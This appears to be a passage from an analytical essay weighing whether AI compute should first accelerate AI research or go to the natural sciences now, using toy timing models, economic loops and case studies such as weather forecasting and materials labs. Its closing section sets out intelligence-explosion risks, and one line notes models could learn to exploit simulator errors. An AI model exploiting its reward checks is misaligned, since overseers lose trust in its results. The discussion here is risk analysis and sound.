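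Comparing tasks within the same subject is one way to separate the two explanations. The Riemann proof is valid, but Alpöge's attempt at a version that people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it helps anyone understand the result. Similarly, in AI research, Claude made training code 52 times faster, which a clock can measure, but expert reviewers rejected the work of agents that had to write a conference paper.

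Other recent AI work follows the same pattern. *From AGI to ASI* lists eight kinds of impressive work by recent AI systems, seven of them in mathematics, computing or chip design. For example, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The only one from the natural sciences is a system that generates and compares ideas for new uses of existing drugs. The list comes from AI researchers, who may have overlooked work in biology, but the imbalance is large.

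Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because a checker can reject a bad proof but doesn't suggest a good one. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore required good ideas from both, and it is unclear how far Claude would have got without his direction.

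Mathematics also has the advantage of needing no new measurements. The Riemann proof was hard to find, but everything it required already followed from known axioms. A clinical trial can also show clearly whether a drug works, but it needs patients, and reasoning can't replace them. Gains in AI research should therefore carry over most easily to science where results are easy to check and enough data already exists, such as much of theoretical physics and some computational chemistry. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof won't extend far beyond mathematics and code. The transfer experiments suggest that it extends to science exams, but nobody has shown that it extends to laboratory work.

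### What models can't learn from text and code

Published papers leave out much of a laboratory scientist's skill. An experienced technician may notice that cells look unhealthy before any instrument shows it, or know that a certain pump leaks when the room is cold. A model trained on papers and code has had little chance to learn this. Laboratories could record more of it with cameras and sensors, but somebody has to install them and work out which recordings matter, and faster AI research doesn't do that by itself.

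It is also hard to learn how to judge noisy evidence by doing AI research, because researchers who doubt a result can often repeat the experiment. A biologist may have one set of patient samples and no way to get more. To decide whether a strange result is a real discovery or was caused by a faulty reagent or chance, the biologist needs experience of similar cases and how they turned out.

The most basic obstacle is a lack of measurements. Progress in AI did carry over to biology with AlphaFold 2, whose network relied heavily on attention, a technique that researchers had developed for translating languages. But AlphaFold 2 also needed the roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had already measured. No comparable collection exists for most of what happens inside a living cell, so a better algorithm has much less data to learn from there.

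AlphaFold is also evidence against waiting for general AI to become good at AI research. People designed it for one problem, and it couldn't write code or improve itself. For problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, specialised systems may deliver much of the benefit first.

Methods that learn from less data would change this. In the earlier example, a skill takes almost four years to learn from two-week experiments on cells. A method that needed a hundredth as many attempts would cut the time to two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its test scores might discover such a method, perhaps one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. The gains from AI research could then spread quickly to fields where data is scarce.

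A trial with 18 patients per group contains a limited amount of information, and no learning method can extract more than that. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI research agents will be better at making measurable improvements to algorithms than at breakthroughs such as a new learning method. An early acceleration of AI research could therefore produce many cheaper and faster models before it produced the learning method that would help biologists most.

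## When improving a tool first beats using it now

The fourth premise is that science would gain more by waiting for better AI than it would lose. Two small models help to test this. Both are illustrations that assume the first three premises and use numbers chosen for simplicity. In the first, a scientist decides when to start a project while other people improve AI. In the second, the same compute can go either to improving AI or to science.

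### Waiting for a faster tool

A long computation can finish sooner if it starts later, as Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed in a half-serious paper that took them two days to write. They assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, and that a researcher buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done. If the job would take N years at today's speed, speed grows at a rate g, and the researcher waits s years before buying, the job is finished after

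s + N × e^(−gs) years.

If a job would take N months on today's computers, and computer speed grows exponentially at a monthly rate g, the researcher will finish soonest by waiting ln(gN)/g months before starting. If N is less than 1/g, the researcher should start immediately. In 1999, 1/g was 26 months. Someone with a 41-month job could take a year off, buy a faster computer and finish three months sooner than if they had started right away.

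Suppose AI's speed at some scientific problem triples every year, so that g is about 1.1 and 1/g is 11 months. If the problem would take 20 years at today's speed, a scientist would finish soonest by waiting 2.8 years before starting. Working at the speed available by then, they would finish 3.7 years from now.

But a scientist who starts now and switches to each better system as it appears finishes after 2.9 years. So waiting helps only if early work commits the scientist to the old tool or uses up something scarce, such as money or patients' tissue samples.

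Space probes are the standard example of lock-in, because nobody can fit a new engine to a probe after launch. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) describes the "incentive trap", in which a faster probe launched later overtakes the first one. The trap weakens as probes approach the speed of light. If a probe travels at a fifth of that speed, no later probe can go more than five times as fast. Similarly, waiting for better AI makes less sense as AI approaches whatever limits it has.

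AI developers face the same choice when they train models. They can add new chips during a training run, but the training method is mostly fixed at the start. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) found that a developer with a deadline should start training 1/g before it, where g is the combined growth rate of methods and hardware. A longer run would produce a worse model than one started later with better methods and hardware. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months.

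Most scientific uses of AI are less rigid. A biologist can take an afternoon to replace the language model they use to read papers, but can't replace a drug molecule halfway through a clinical trial without starting again. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models the cases in between, for a business that can adopt AI now, run a small pilot or wait. The result depends on how much of AI's later improvement a system adopted now could capture. Suppose adopting later is certain to be worthwhile, and early use would make the business 50% better at using AI. Faster AI progress then favours waiting over adopting now only if a system adopted now would capture less than two thirds of the improvement.

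Early work also teaches people how to use the tool. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* describes teaching games that its writer spent years building. Newer AI could largely produce them from a prompt, but the writer could not have got it to do so without the experience of building them.

Still, early work on a purely computational problem may achieve very little. In the 20-year example, a scientist who does nothing for the first year and then upgrades continuously finishes only four weeks later than one who starts today. If that year's compute or staff time could speed up AI research instead, the delay might well be worth it.

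### Sharing one stock of compute

In the second model, a single stock of compute goes either to AI research or to science. When all of it goes to AI research, AI's usefulness to science grows at rate g. When all of it goes to science, it produces one unit of science a year at today's level of AI, and proportionally more as AI improves. The aim is to produce as much science as possible before a deadline.

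Suppose τ years remain. A day of compute spent on science produces a day's worth of results. The same day spent on AI research makes AI better by a fraction g/365, which benefits every later day of science and adds gτ days' worth of results in total. AI research is therefore the better use while gτ is greater than 1, which means until 1/g years remain, and science is better afterwards. This is the same 1/g as in the waiting model.

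If the deadline is five years away and AI triples in usefulness each year, the company should do AI research for 4.1 years and science for the last 11 months.

| Plan | Units of science in five years |
|---|---|
| Science only | 5 |
| Half the compute on each throughout | 13 |
| A tenth on science for 4.1 years, then all of it | 58 |
| AI research for 4.1 years, then science | 81 |

This is the strongest case for putting AI research first, but it depends heavily on g, the growth rate of AI's usefulness to science. If AI improved by only about 10% a year, 1/g would be ten years and applying AI to science should start at once. The historical pace of AI progress is a poor guide to g, because companies were adding chips and staff at the same time. If usefulness to science grows half as fast as algorithmic efficiency, the best plan yields 10 units instead of 81.

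Biologists use almost the same model for annual plants, which can turn their energy into leaves or seeds before the season ends. Leaves are the equivalent of AI research because they capture more energy. In the model used in *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019), the best plan is to grow only leaves and then only seeds. The plant should switch when its growth rate, added up over the rest of the season, equals 1. If the growth rate is a constant g, the plant should switch 1/g before the season ends.

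### When there is no deadline

Five years is an arbitrary horizon. Without a deadline, the simple model implies, absurdly, that science should never start, because another year of AI research would always yield more science later. Economists met this problem in the Feldman–Mahalanobis model of industrialisation, which the Soviet engineer G. A. Fel'dman proposed in 1928 and the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed independently. In this model, factories that make machines can equip either more machine factories or factories for consumer goods. Equipping machine factories first means fewer consumer goods now and more later.

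The wait can be long. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) gives an example in which machine factories produce a quarter of their own value in new equipment each year, and nothing wears out. If one country uses 80% of this equipment to expand its machine factories and another uses 20%, the first takes about 12 years to catch up with the second in consumer goods.

Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, avoids endlessly postponing consumption by assuming that people discount the future and that extra consumption matters less to them as they become richer. Under these assumptions, a country with too few machine factories should build only those until it has the right balance, then expand machine and consumer-goods factories together. If the discount rate is higher than the productivity of capital, building more machine factories is never worthwhile.

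Araujo (2009), in *Optimal Investment Specific Technological Progress Allocation in a Two Sector Model*, adds technical progress and derives the share of investment that should go back into making machines:

(productivity − discount rate) / productivity.

If AI research takes the place of machine factories in the model, with a productivity of 1.1 and a discount rate of 5%, about 95% of compute should go to AI research and 5% to science, indefinitely. After about three years, that 5% would produce as much science as all of the compute does today. AI research gets strong priority, but the order isn't strict, because some compute always goes to science.

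Discounting matters much less when there is a deadline. In the five-year example, a 5% discount rate moves the switch to science only about a week earlier. A rate above g would rule out doing AI research first, but g is 1.1, and hardly anyone discounts the future that steeply.

India based its second five-year plan, which began in 1956, on Mahalanobis's model. Within about two years the country was struggling with inflation and a shortage of foreign currency, neither of which the model included. A strict order of applications is risky when it relies on a model that may leave out the scarcest input.

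### Ten years in the laboratory

Now suppose the 20-year problem is to design a drug, and that another ten years of laboratory work and trials must follow. The scientist who starts now and keeps upgrading gets the drug to patients in 12.9 years, and the one who waits and then works at a fixed speed takes 13.7 years. Both are much faster than the 30 years it would take at today's speed, but no amount of AI research can bring the total below ten years.

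In the shared-compute model, computing must finish early enough to leave time for laboratory work. To have treatments in 15 years, a company must finish computing in five, and it should still devote the first 4.1 of those years to AI research. To have treatments in less than ten years, scientists have to rely on drugs that are already in the laboratory or in trials, because the results of putting more compute into either AI research or new designs would come too late.

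The conclusion is very different for laboratory work that could begin today, such as testing an existing drug or following patients to find early signs of a disease. AI research doesn't speed up this work. If ten years of it began after 4.1 years of AI research, it would end in 14.1 years instead of ten. Starting a year later delays the result by a full year, compared with four weeks for the purely computational problem.

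Waiting could still be worthwhile if better AI shortened the laboratory work, as Amodei expects it sometimes will. After a one-year wait, the work would have to take less than nine years instead of ten. Researchers would also miss what they could have learned from the first year of experiments. Adding long experiments therefore weakens the case for a strict order more than any other change to the models, but it doesn't affect the case for improving AI before using it on calculations.

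### Diminishing returns

The shared-compute model assumes that science can use any amount of compute equally well. In practice, scientists would use the first chips on their most promising problems and later chips on less promising ones. The table shows what share of the compute should go to science in the five-year example if returns diminish moderately or strongly.

| Years left | No diminishing returns | Four times the effort doubles the results | Each doubling of effort adds the same amount |
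|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 18% | 46% |
| 1 | 0% | 83% | 91% |

In all three cases, science gets everything in the last 11 months. But with diminishing returns, it also gets something from the first day.

Evidence from plants supports this result. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* (Wenk and Falster, 2015) reports that early models implied every plant should grow first and then put everything into seeds, but that only about 100 kinds of tree and a few other long-lived plants do this. Most plants shift gradually from growth to reproduction. Later models reproduced the gradual shift by including effects such as insects destroying more flowers when a plant produces more of them.

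AI research has diminishing returns too. If four times the compute makes AI research only twice as fast, science should start getting some of the compute 1.4 years before the deadline and have 63% of it when one year is left. Ideas may also get harder to find. If the growth rate of AI's usefulness halves each time AI becomes four times as useful, the switch to science comes after 2.7 years instead of 4.1, and the total falls from 81 units to 14. That is still almost three times as much as science alone would produce. Diminishing returns make it better to split the compute for a time than to switch it all at once, but unless they are very strong, most of the early compute should still go to AI research.

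### Uncertainty about g and about the deadline

Nobody knows g, but a company might be able to estimate it without losing much output. Suppose it spends six months on AI research and then measures how much more useful AI has become to scientists. If g turns out to be 0.1, the company switches to science and produces 4.7 units by the deadline instead of 5. If g is 1.1, it continues the AI research and produces 81. Even a 1% chance of the higher value would make the trial worthwhile on average.

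We should be suspicious of such averages, because a tiny chance of an enormous total can outweigh almost anything. But the conclusion also holds if we count more cautiously and value each doubling of the total equally, so that going from 5 units to 10 is as good as going from 40 to 80. The trial is then worthwhile if the chance is above about 2%. Uncertainty about g is therefore a reason to start with AI research, but a poor reason to commit to it for four years.

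A similar argument supports small pilot projects in science. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting whenever the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both pilots and waiting more valuable in the model, but doesn't change the value of full adoption. A laboratory that tests today's AI on a few experiments learns what data it will need later and can postpone rebuilding everything around a system that may soon be out of date.

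Uncertainty about the deadline is more dangerous. If a five-year project loses its funding after four years, a company that followed the strict order has produced no science. One that gave science a tenth of its compute has produced about 5 units, more than the 4 it would have got from doing only science. If the deadline holds, reserving that tenth reduces the total from 81 units to 58, but it protects against an early end. A company that had planned to do no science before the last year might also find it hard to switch even then.

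Annual bee colonies face the same risk, as they must switch from raising workers to raising males and future queens before winter. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* that the best time to switch is earlier when season length is less predictable, and that the best switch is still abrupt unless the variation is extreme. Bad years weigh heavily in their measure of success because one year without offspring ends a family line.

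A planner who cared only about the average would do the opposite. If the deadline is equally likely to come after three years or seven, doing AI research for 6.1 years gives the highest average. That produces about 730 units half the time and nothing the other half. Uncertainty about the deadline can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for the strict order, depending on how bad it would be to end up with nothing. It weakens the case for a society that needs some medical progress whatever happens.

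### People who are harmed by delay

So far, a unit of science has counted the same whenever it arrived, but a treatment found in the first year can help people in every later year. If the value of each result is proportional to the time left before the deadline, the best time to switch from AI research to science is 2/g before the deadline, or 1.8 years in the example. The first 3.2 years still go to AI research, and the total benefit is more than four times that of doing science alone.

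These totals don't show who benefits. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 200 million over those 3.2 years. A few more years of science at today's pace would save only a small fraction of them, so most would die under either plan. But the people it would have saved get nothing from the larger total that comes later. Anyone who gives their claims extra weight therefore has a reason to start science earlier, and the models can't show that this reason is outweighed, because they count only totals.

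Laboratory time also affects who is harmed by a delay. A patient with two years to live could benefit from better AI if it led to a quicker diagnosis or a new use for an approved drug. But if a treatment needs ten years of trials, that patient won't live to receive it, whether compute goes first to AI research or to the natural sciences. Concern for people who are ill now is therefore a strong argument against delaying trials and uses of AI that can help within a few years, but a weaker one against improving AI before using it to design new molecules.

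Bostrom instead asks how long to postpone launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also end most disease. He finds that the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, and short when it progresses very quickly or very slowly. Gottbrath's formula has the same pattern. For a problem that would take 20 years at today's computing speed, the best wait is longest, at 7.4 years, when speed grows by about 15% a year. If it grows more slowly, waiting gains too little, and if it grows faster, a shorter wait is enough. Very rapid AI progress would therefore reduce the harm from delay as well as increase its benefit.

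In Bostrom's model, discounting usually favours a later launch, because the risk of death is immediate while most of the extra years of life are far away. In the shared-compute model, which has no such risk, discounting instead favours earlier science. An argument from discounting is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the delay is meant to achieve.

### Staff and laboratories that cannot move

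The case for a strict order applies to compute and to engineers who could work on either AI research or the natural sciences. Laboratories and their staff should keep working, because a cell biologist can do little to improve a training method, lab equipment can't help at all, and leaving them idle would not speed up AI research. Weitzman mainly criticized the Feldman–Mahalanobis model for treating all capital as equally hard to move. Machine tools can't bake bread, but a power station can supply a bakery as easily as a machine factory. Compute is like electricity in this respect, because a company can move chips from AI research to science within days.

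The less compute laboratories can use, the earlier they should start using AI. If they can use only a tenth of the chips, because they lack the instruments or people to test more ideas, they should start 2.3 years before the deadline instead of 0.9. If they can use only 1%, they should start 4.2 years before, and below about 0.4% they should start at once, even though AI triples in usefulness every year. This is because supplying them takes less compute away from AI research, and because it is harder for them to make up for lost time later.

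Compute for the natural sciences could come from the share that serves customers instead of from AI research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Much of the rest serves customers. If a company moved 1% of its chips from customers to laboratories, biologists could start using AI now without slowing AI research.

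## Reasons to apply AI to the natural sciences now

Whether laboratories should get even 1% of the chips depends on what they could do with them today. The case for starting now is that AI already produces useful science, science can help pay for and build better AI, and experiments provide data that AI research doesn't.

### Results that science already has

Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years and caused $1.4 trillion in losses, according to Google DeepMind (2026). In August 2026, the company published a model in *Nature* that predicts a cyclone's track, strength and wind structure. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Google DeepMind compares this to about a decade of progress in meteorology.

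Some evidence also comes from outside the company. Brian McNoldy, a climate scientist at the University of Miami, compared forecasts for 13 named storms in the 2025 Atlantic season. TechSpot (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's forecasts were much better than those of traditional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. McNoldy's results were preliminary, and the sample was small.

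Storms kill an average of 14,000 people a year. If an extra day's warning prevented just 2% of those deaths, it would save 280 lives a year. The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on how many people hear the forecast and can leave. But a better model in 2029 would come too late for a storm in 2027, so waiting for it would mean losing whatever good the present model could do until then.

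Some patients can't wait either. OpenAI's *AI in Science & Research* describes how Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, used AI when he began to run out of standard treatments for bone cancer. Jacob Stern, a geneticist working with him, used AI to review papers, suggest hypotheses and analyse genetic data from the tumour. They developed several experimental treatments, including a personalised vaccine. By March 2026, after targeted radioactive treatment and surgery, Sijbrandij had no detectable cancer. He is one patient with unusual resources, and we can't tell how much of his recovery was due to AI, but his case shows AI can already help with the slow work of finding options for a rare disease.

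Results in materials science are more mixed, because AI seems to be much better at proposing materials than at working out how to make them. The start-up Discovered Materials asked seven leading models to find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers need. According to its *Material Discovery Bench*, all seven succeeded in simulations, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four materials per run. But only one material from any of the models had a plausible recipe, and the company is still trying to make the materials in its laboratory.

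Simulating a material can be useful even when nobody makes it immediately. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a difficult kind of simulation from start to finish, so that scientists who aren't specialists can use it.

All these gains may look small in a few years. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades. The shared-compute model supports the same conclusion. But small gains are still worth having if we give up little to get them.

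Some research problems take very little computing to solve. OpenAI says that the mathematical results it released together in October 2026 took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). A theoretical physicist might get a useful result with a similar amount, which would hardly slow AI research. The hardest problems take far more computing. For example, OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours.

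### Better chips from better physics and chemistry

AI research needs chips, and better chips depend on physics and chemistry. If AI helps scientists find better materials and manufacturing methods, AI companies can eventually get more compute and use it to build better AI. This hardware loop also includes energy, because data centres need power.

The insulators are a good example. According to Discovered Materials, AI chips waste most of their energy moving data between memory and the circuits that do the calculations. Stacking the two would shorten the distance, but the stack overheats because present insulators conduct heat poorly. The company says better insulators could make chips ten times as good. It hopes to profit from such materials, so the figure is probably optimistic.

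The main objection is that the hardware loop is slow. Suppose a new insulator takes eight years to reach chips in data centres. If AI companies automate their research in two years and software alone then causes an intelligence explosion, the insulator will arrive too late to matter. A tenfold gain is also less impressive than it sounds, because companies would get ten times as much compute in about two years just by installing more chips, if the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate.

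However, companies can't add chips at that rate forever, and the hardware loop is slow, so it has to start early to be useful. Its value therefore depends on how much software can improve with a fixed stock of chips, and the estimates of how well labour can replace compute don't settle that question.

The hardware loop argument also applies to only some of the natural sciences. Work on semiconductors, cooling and power generation could lead to more compute, but a cancer drug won't. Anyone who argues for applying AI now to medicine needs another reason, such as the patients it could help.

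### How revenue could keep AI progress accelerating

Companies can spend the revenue from useful AI products on chips and data to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop already operates within individual companies. A company can buy more chips as its own revenue grows, even if AI hasn't transformed the whole economy.

The Jones equation shows how this could make up for a weak software loop. In the slowing case from earlier, where λ was 0.4 and β was 0.6, each tripling of algorithmic efficiency reduces the growth rate by 20% if the company has the same number of chips. If the better AI also earns enough for the company to double its chips, the growth rate rises by 6%. To keep the growth rate constant, the company would need 1.7 times as many chips for each tripling of efficiency.

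Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

core loop + revenue spent on training + revenue spent on research > 1.

In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the second loop, revenue pays for training compute and data, and in the third, it pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. Chips no longer count as an outside input here, because revenue from AI pays for them.

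Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 9% per point of capability. Compared with the threshold of 15%, this puts the strength of the core loop at about 0.6, so the last two loops would have to add more than 0.4 to bring the total above 1. The second loop would add this much by itself if tripling training compute improved AI enough to raise revenue by more than about 55%. The third loop and any new data would reduce the revenue increase needed.

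A gain of 55% is plausible for a successful AI company, but the formula optimistically assumes that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to revenue. If every company tries to buy more chips at once, prices will rise and each dollar will buy less compute. The formula also doesn't show how quickly progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main estimates partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

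*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines the hardware and economic loops in one model. The model divides the economy into sectors whose research can help each other. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which can happen even when no single sector could keep accelerating by itself.

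In one simulation based on recent trends, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years, which in practice could mean extremely fast growth. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks AI can't do yet don't prevent a singularity if AI learns them quickly enough.

This is a good argument against applying AI only to AI research, but not for putting science first. In the simulation, AI still takes over all software research. A company could give AI research strong priority while AI did 5% of the work elsewhere, and much of that 5% might be outside physics, chemistry and biology.

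The economic loop doesn't depend on science either. AI companies can pay for chips by selling programming tools and office assistants, which earn money within months, while a drug such as rentosertib may earn nothing for a decade. AI companies might earn money sooner by selling their models to drug companies than by developing drugs themselves.

AI for science has some customers. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology, created the company Edison Scientific because many people wanted to use its system for commercial work. *Announcing Edison Scientific* explains that for-profit investors could provide much more money, much faster, than FutureHouse's donors. FutureHouse could then save donations for basic research that nobody else would fund. Revenue can therefore help AI in science grow, even if it is small compared with what AI companies earn from other products.

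### What laboratories can teach AI

Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT and later led the OpenAI team that trains models after pretraining. He left in 2025 to start Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials research at Google DeepMind. They raised $300 million to build an "AI scientist" and automated laboratories for it to use. Few people know more than Fedus about improving language models, yet he chose to go straight to physical experiments.

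His main reason is that the internet doesn't contain good enough data about materials. According to 机器之心, he says that two groups can do the same experiment and get different results, and that papers often omit important details of how they made a material. They also rarely report failures. Suppose scientists try 100 recipes and ten work. If they publish all ten successes and only one failure, a model trained on their papers will learn from data with a success rate of 91% instead of 10%. A laboratory that records everything can correct this.

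Fedus also argues that reasoning can't replace experiments. An extremely intelligent system could read every paper, reject contradictory claims and run simulations, but it might still have several possible answers and no way to choose between them. This is true, but it doesn't prove that the experiments should happen now, because a better system might narrow down the answers further and need fewer experiments. The case for starting early is stronger for measurements that any future system would need, such as basic data on how common materials behave.

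Periodic Labs uses experiments to train its models as well as to test their proposals. According to Contrary Research, a model reads the relevant papers and runs simulations to choose promising materials. The laboratory then makes and measures them, and the experimental result becomes the model's reward in reinforcement learning, even if it contradicts the simulation.

In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Pandey describes a model that proposes superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Most work only at very low temperatures, so the model would get a higher reward for one that works at a higher temperature. Pandey, who works at Periodic Labs, claims that testing a model's proposals this way makes physics "as hill-climbable as math or coding". That is too optimistic, because testing a material in a furnace takes much longer than testing a program on a computer.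 Simulations are faster, but a model could learn to exploit their errors.

In September 2026, Periodic Labs released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. It interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which scientists use to work out how the atoms in a material are arranged. The company trained it on data from its own laboratory and reports that it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at this task. Periodic Labs also designed the test, and Neon may have an advantage because it was trained on data from the same laboratory. Still, the result suggests that even a very good general model lacks some skills that models can learn from laboratory data.

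The laboratory also needed better AI sooner than Fedus had expected. Soon after the company started a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers said they couldn't make sense of all the data it produced. At least in this case, analysis had become the bottleneck, which weakens the objection that laboratories can't use more AI until they have more robots.

It is less clear whether laboratory data would make AI better at anything else. In one of the experiments described earlier, training on knowledge-heavy subjects helped small models with mathematics and code, but that training used written problems instead of measurements. Learning to interpret X-ray patterns may not help a model work out why a training run failed. For now, laboratory data is a good reason to start work on AI for science, but any benefit to AI research is speculative.

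Periodic Labs chose materials partly because experiments on them are fairly quick and good simulators already exist. FutureHouse chose biology on the grounds that it is the science most likely to improve people's lives in the coming decades, through medicine, food and climate (Rodriques, 2023, *Announcing FutureHouse*). Rodriques adds that biologists can now test tens of thousands of hypotheses in a single experiment.

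Neither company has shown that its route is faster than waiting for better general AI. McKay notes in *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* that earlier projects could already find and make new materials quickly. But critics say those projects mostly showed that the materials would be stable, not that anyone would want to use them.

### The argument for automating everything else

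Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work, and that research of any kind will contribute much less. On this view, concentrating on either AI research or the natural sciences would be a mistake.

Erdil and Barnett start with economic history. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. According to official statistics, research funded by private companies contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public research. Research therefore accounts for only about 20% of the growth. Buildings, machines and other capital account for about half, while better management and learning on the job explain much of the rest.

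By one estimate, 1% more labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. Companies keep only part of the benefit from their research because others copy and build on it, so they have less reason to use AI for research than its value to society would suggest.

This comparison is less decisive if AI labour is scarce. The United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. Enough AI labour to double the research workforce would therefore increase the rest of the workforce by only 5%, which would raise output once, by about 3%. If doubling the number of researchers doubled research's contribution to growth, annual growth would rise by 0.4 percentage points. Output would then be 3% higher after seven or eight years, and the gain would keep growing. Shortages of equipment or harder problems would delay this,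 so research looks like a slow way to raise output, though it may still be worthwhile.

Economic output also excludes much of what people want from science. A treatment that gives a retired person ten more healthy years may add almost nothing to GDP. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about economic value, someone who cares mainly about curing diseases could still put biology first.

They also argue that research is hard to automate. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning would be enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. The other eight involve things like preparing tissue samples, using instruments and managing long projects. They conclude that AI will be able to do many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace scientists.

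This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon take over medicine, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will soon take over AI research, where almost all the work happens on computers. AI's growing share of the work at AI companies in 2026 also suggests that AI could take over AI research before it takes over most other jobs.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research would cause an explosion anyway, because researchers would run short of compute for experiments. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories is 0.7. If the elasticity were the same in AI research, algorithms would improve less than tenfold before progress slowed. Factories may be a poor guide, though, and estimates for AI companies vary widely. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the evidence is weak.

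They also observe that better programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without making science dramatically faster. But people still had to do the rest, so we can't infer from this what would happen if AI did all of the research.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the economic loop is a reason to use AI throughout the economy, where science is only one of many uses. Revenue from AI office work would pay for more chips, which would help both AI research and the natural sciences. This would weaken the case for starting with AI research, but it wouldn't be a reason to start with science instead.

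### Doing both at once

The largest AI companies haven't strictly put either AI research or the natural sciences first. Google DeepMind develops general models, but it also publishes specialised systems such as its hurricane model. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) describes the company's work on "root node" problems in biology, materials science and mathematics. Solving one of these problems opens the way to solving many others. This is a reasonable way to choose which scientific problems to work on now, because an early solution gives other scientists more time to build on it.

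OpenAI is working on an automated researcher, and it also has a vice president for science, a partnership with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a life sciences model called GPT-Rosalind.

Governments are also now funding the use of AI in science. In October 2026, the US Department of Energy announced funding for a project that will use AI to study catalysis, the use of substances to speed up chemical reactions. SLAC, the national laboratory leading the project, will also help with eight others, in fields that include microelectronics, fusion energy and biology (SLAC, 2026). The microelectronics and fusion projects could eventually contribute to the hardware loop.

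Different organisations can also start with different applications. Recursive Superintelligence is beginning with AI research and Periodic Labs with experiments, and investors have funded both. The two companies still compete for chips and for people like Fedus, but neither has to wait for the other to finish.

Companies' use of AI in the natural sciences doesn't prove that they should use it there now. A scientific result can attract customers, staff and favourable publicity even if the same effort would have achieved more in AI research. We also don't know how evenly companies divide their resources between the two. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of companies' research spending goes on running AI systems that do research, and a list of scientific projects doesn't show how many chips each one uses. A company could publish a new scientific result every month while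 giving AI research nearly all of its experimental compute.

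## The risks of each order

The fifth premise is that the risks of putting AI research first are acceptable. Every order has risks, including the present mixture, so a risk counts against putting AI research first only if another order would avoid or reduce it.

### Automated AI research

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous. The simplest is that AI could improve faster than society can adapt. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and job losses are risks at any pace, but faster progress leaves less time to prepare for them or to agree not to develop certain capabilities.

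AI would also speed up defences, but not always as much as it speeds up attacks. In cybersecurity, AI can repair a flaw in code about as quickly as it can find one, though organisations still have to install the repair. Biological threats are harder to defend against. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

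Ord adds that the jumps between models would get larger. If a company kept releasing a new model every three months while AI progress became ten times as fast, each model would improve on the last by as much as models now improve in two and a half years. People learn about AI's dangers from models that can cause trouble but not a catastrophe, and larger jumps might skip those models. Releasing models ten times as often would keep the jumps small, but would leave only nine days to learn from each model.

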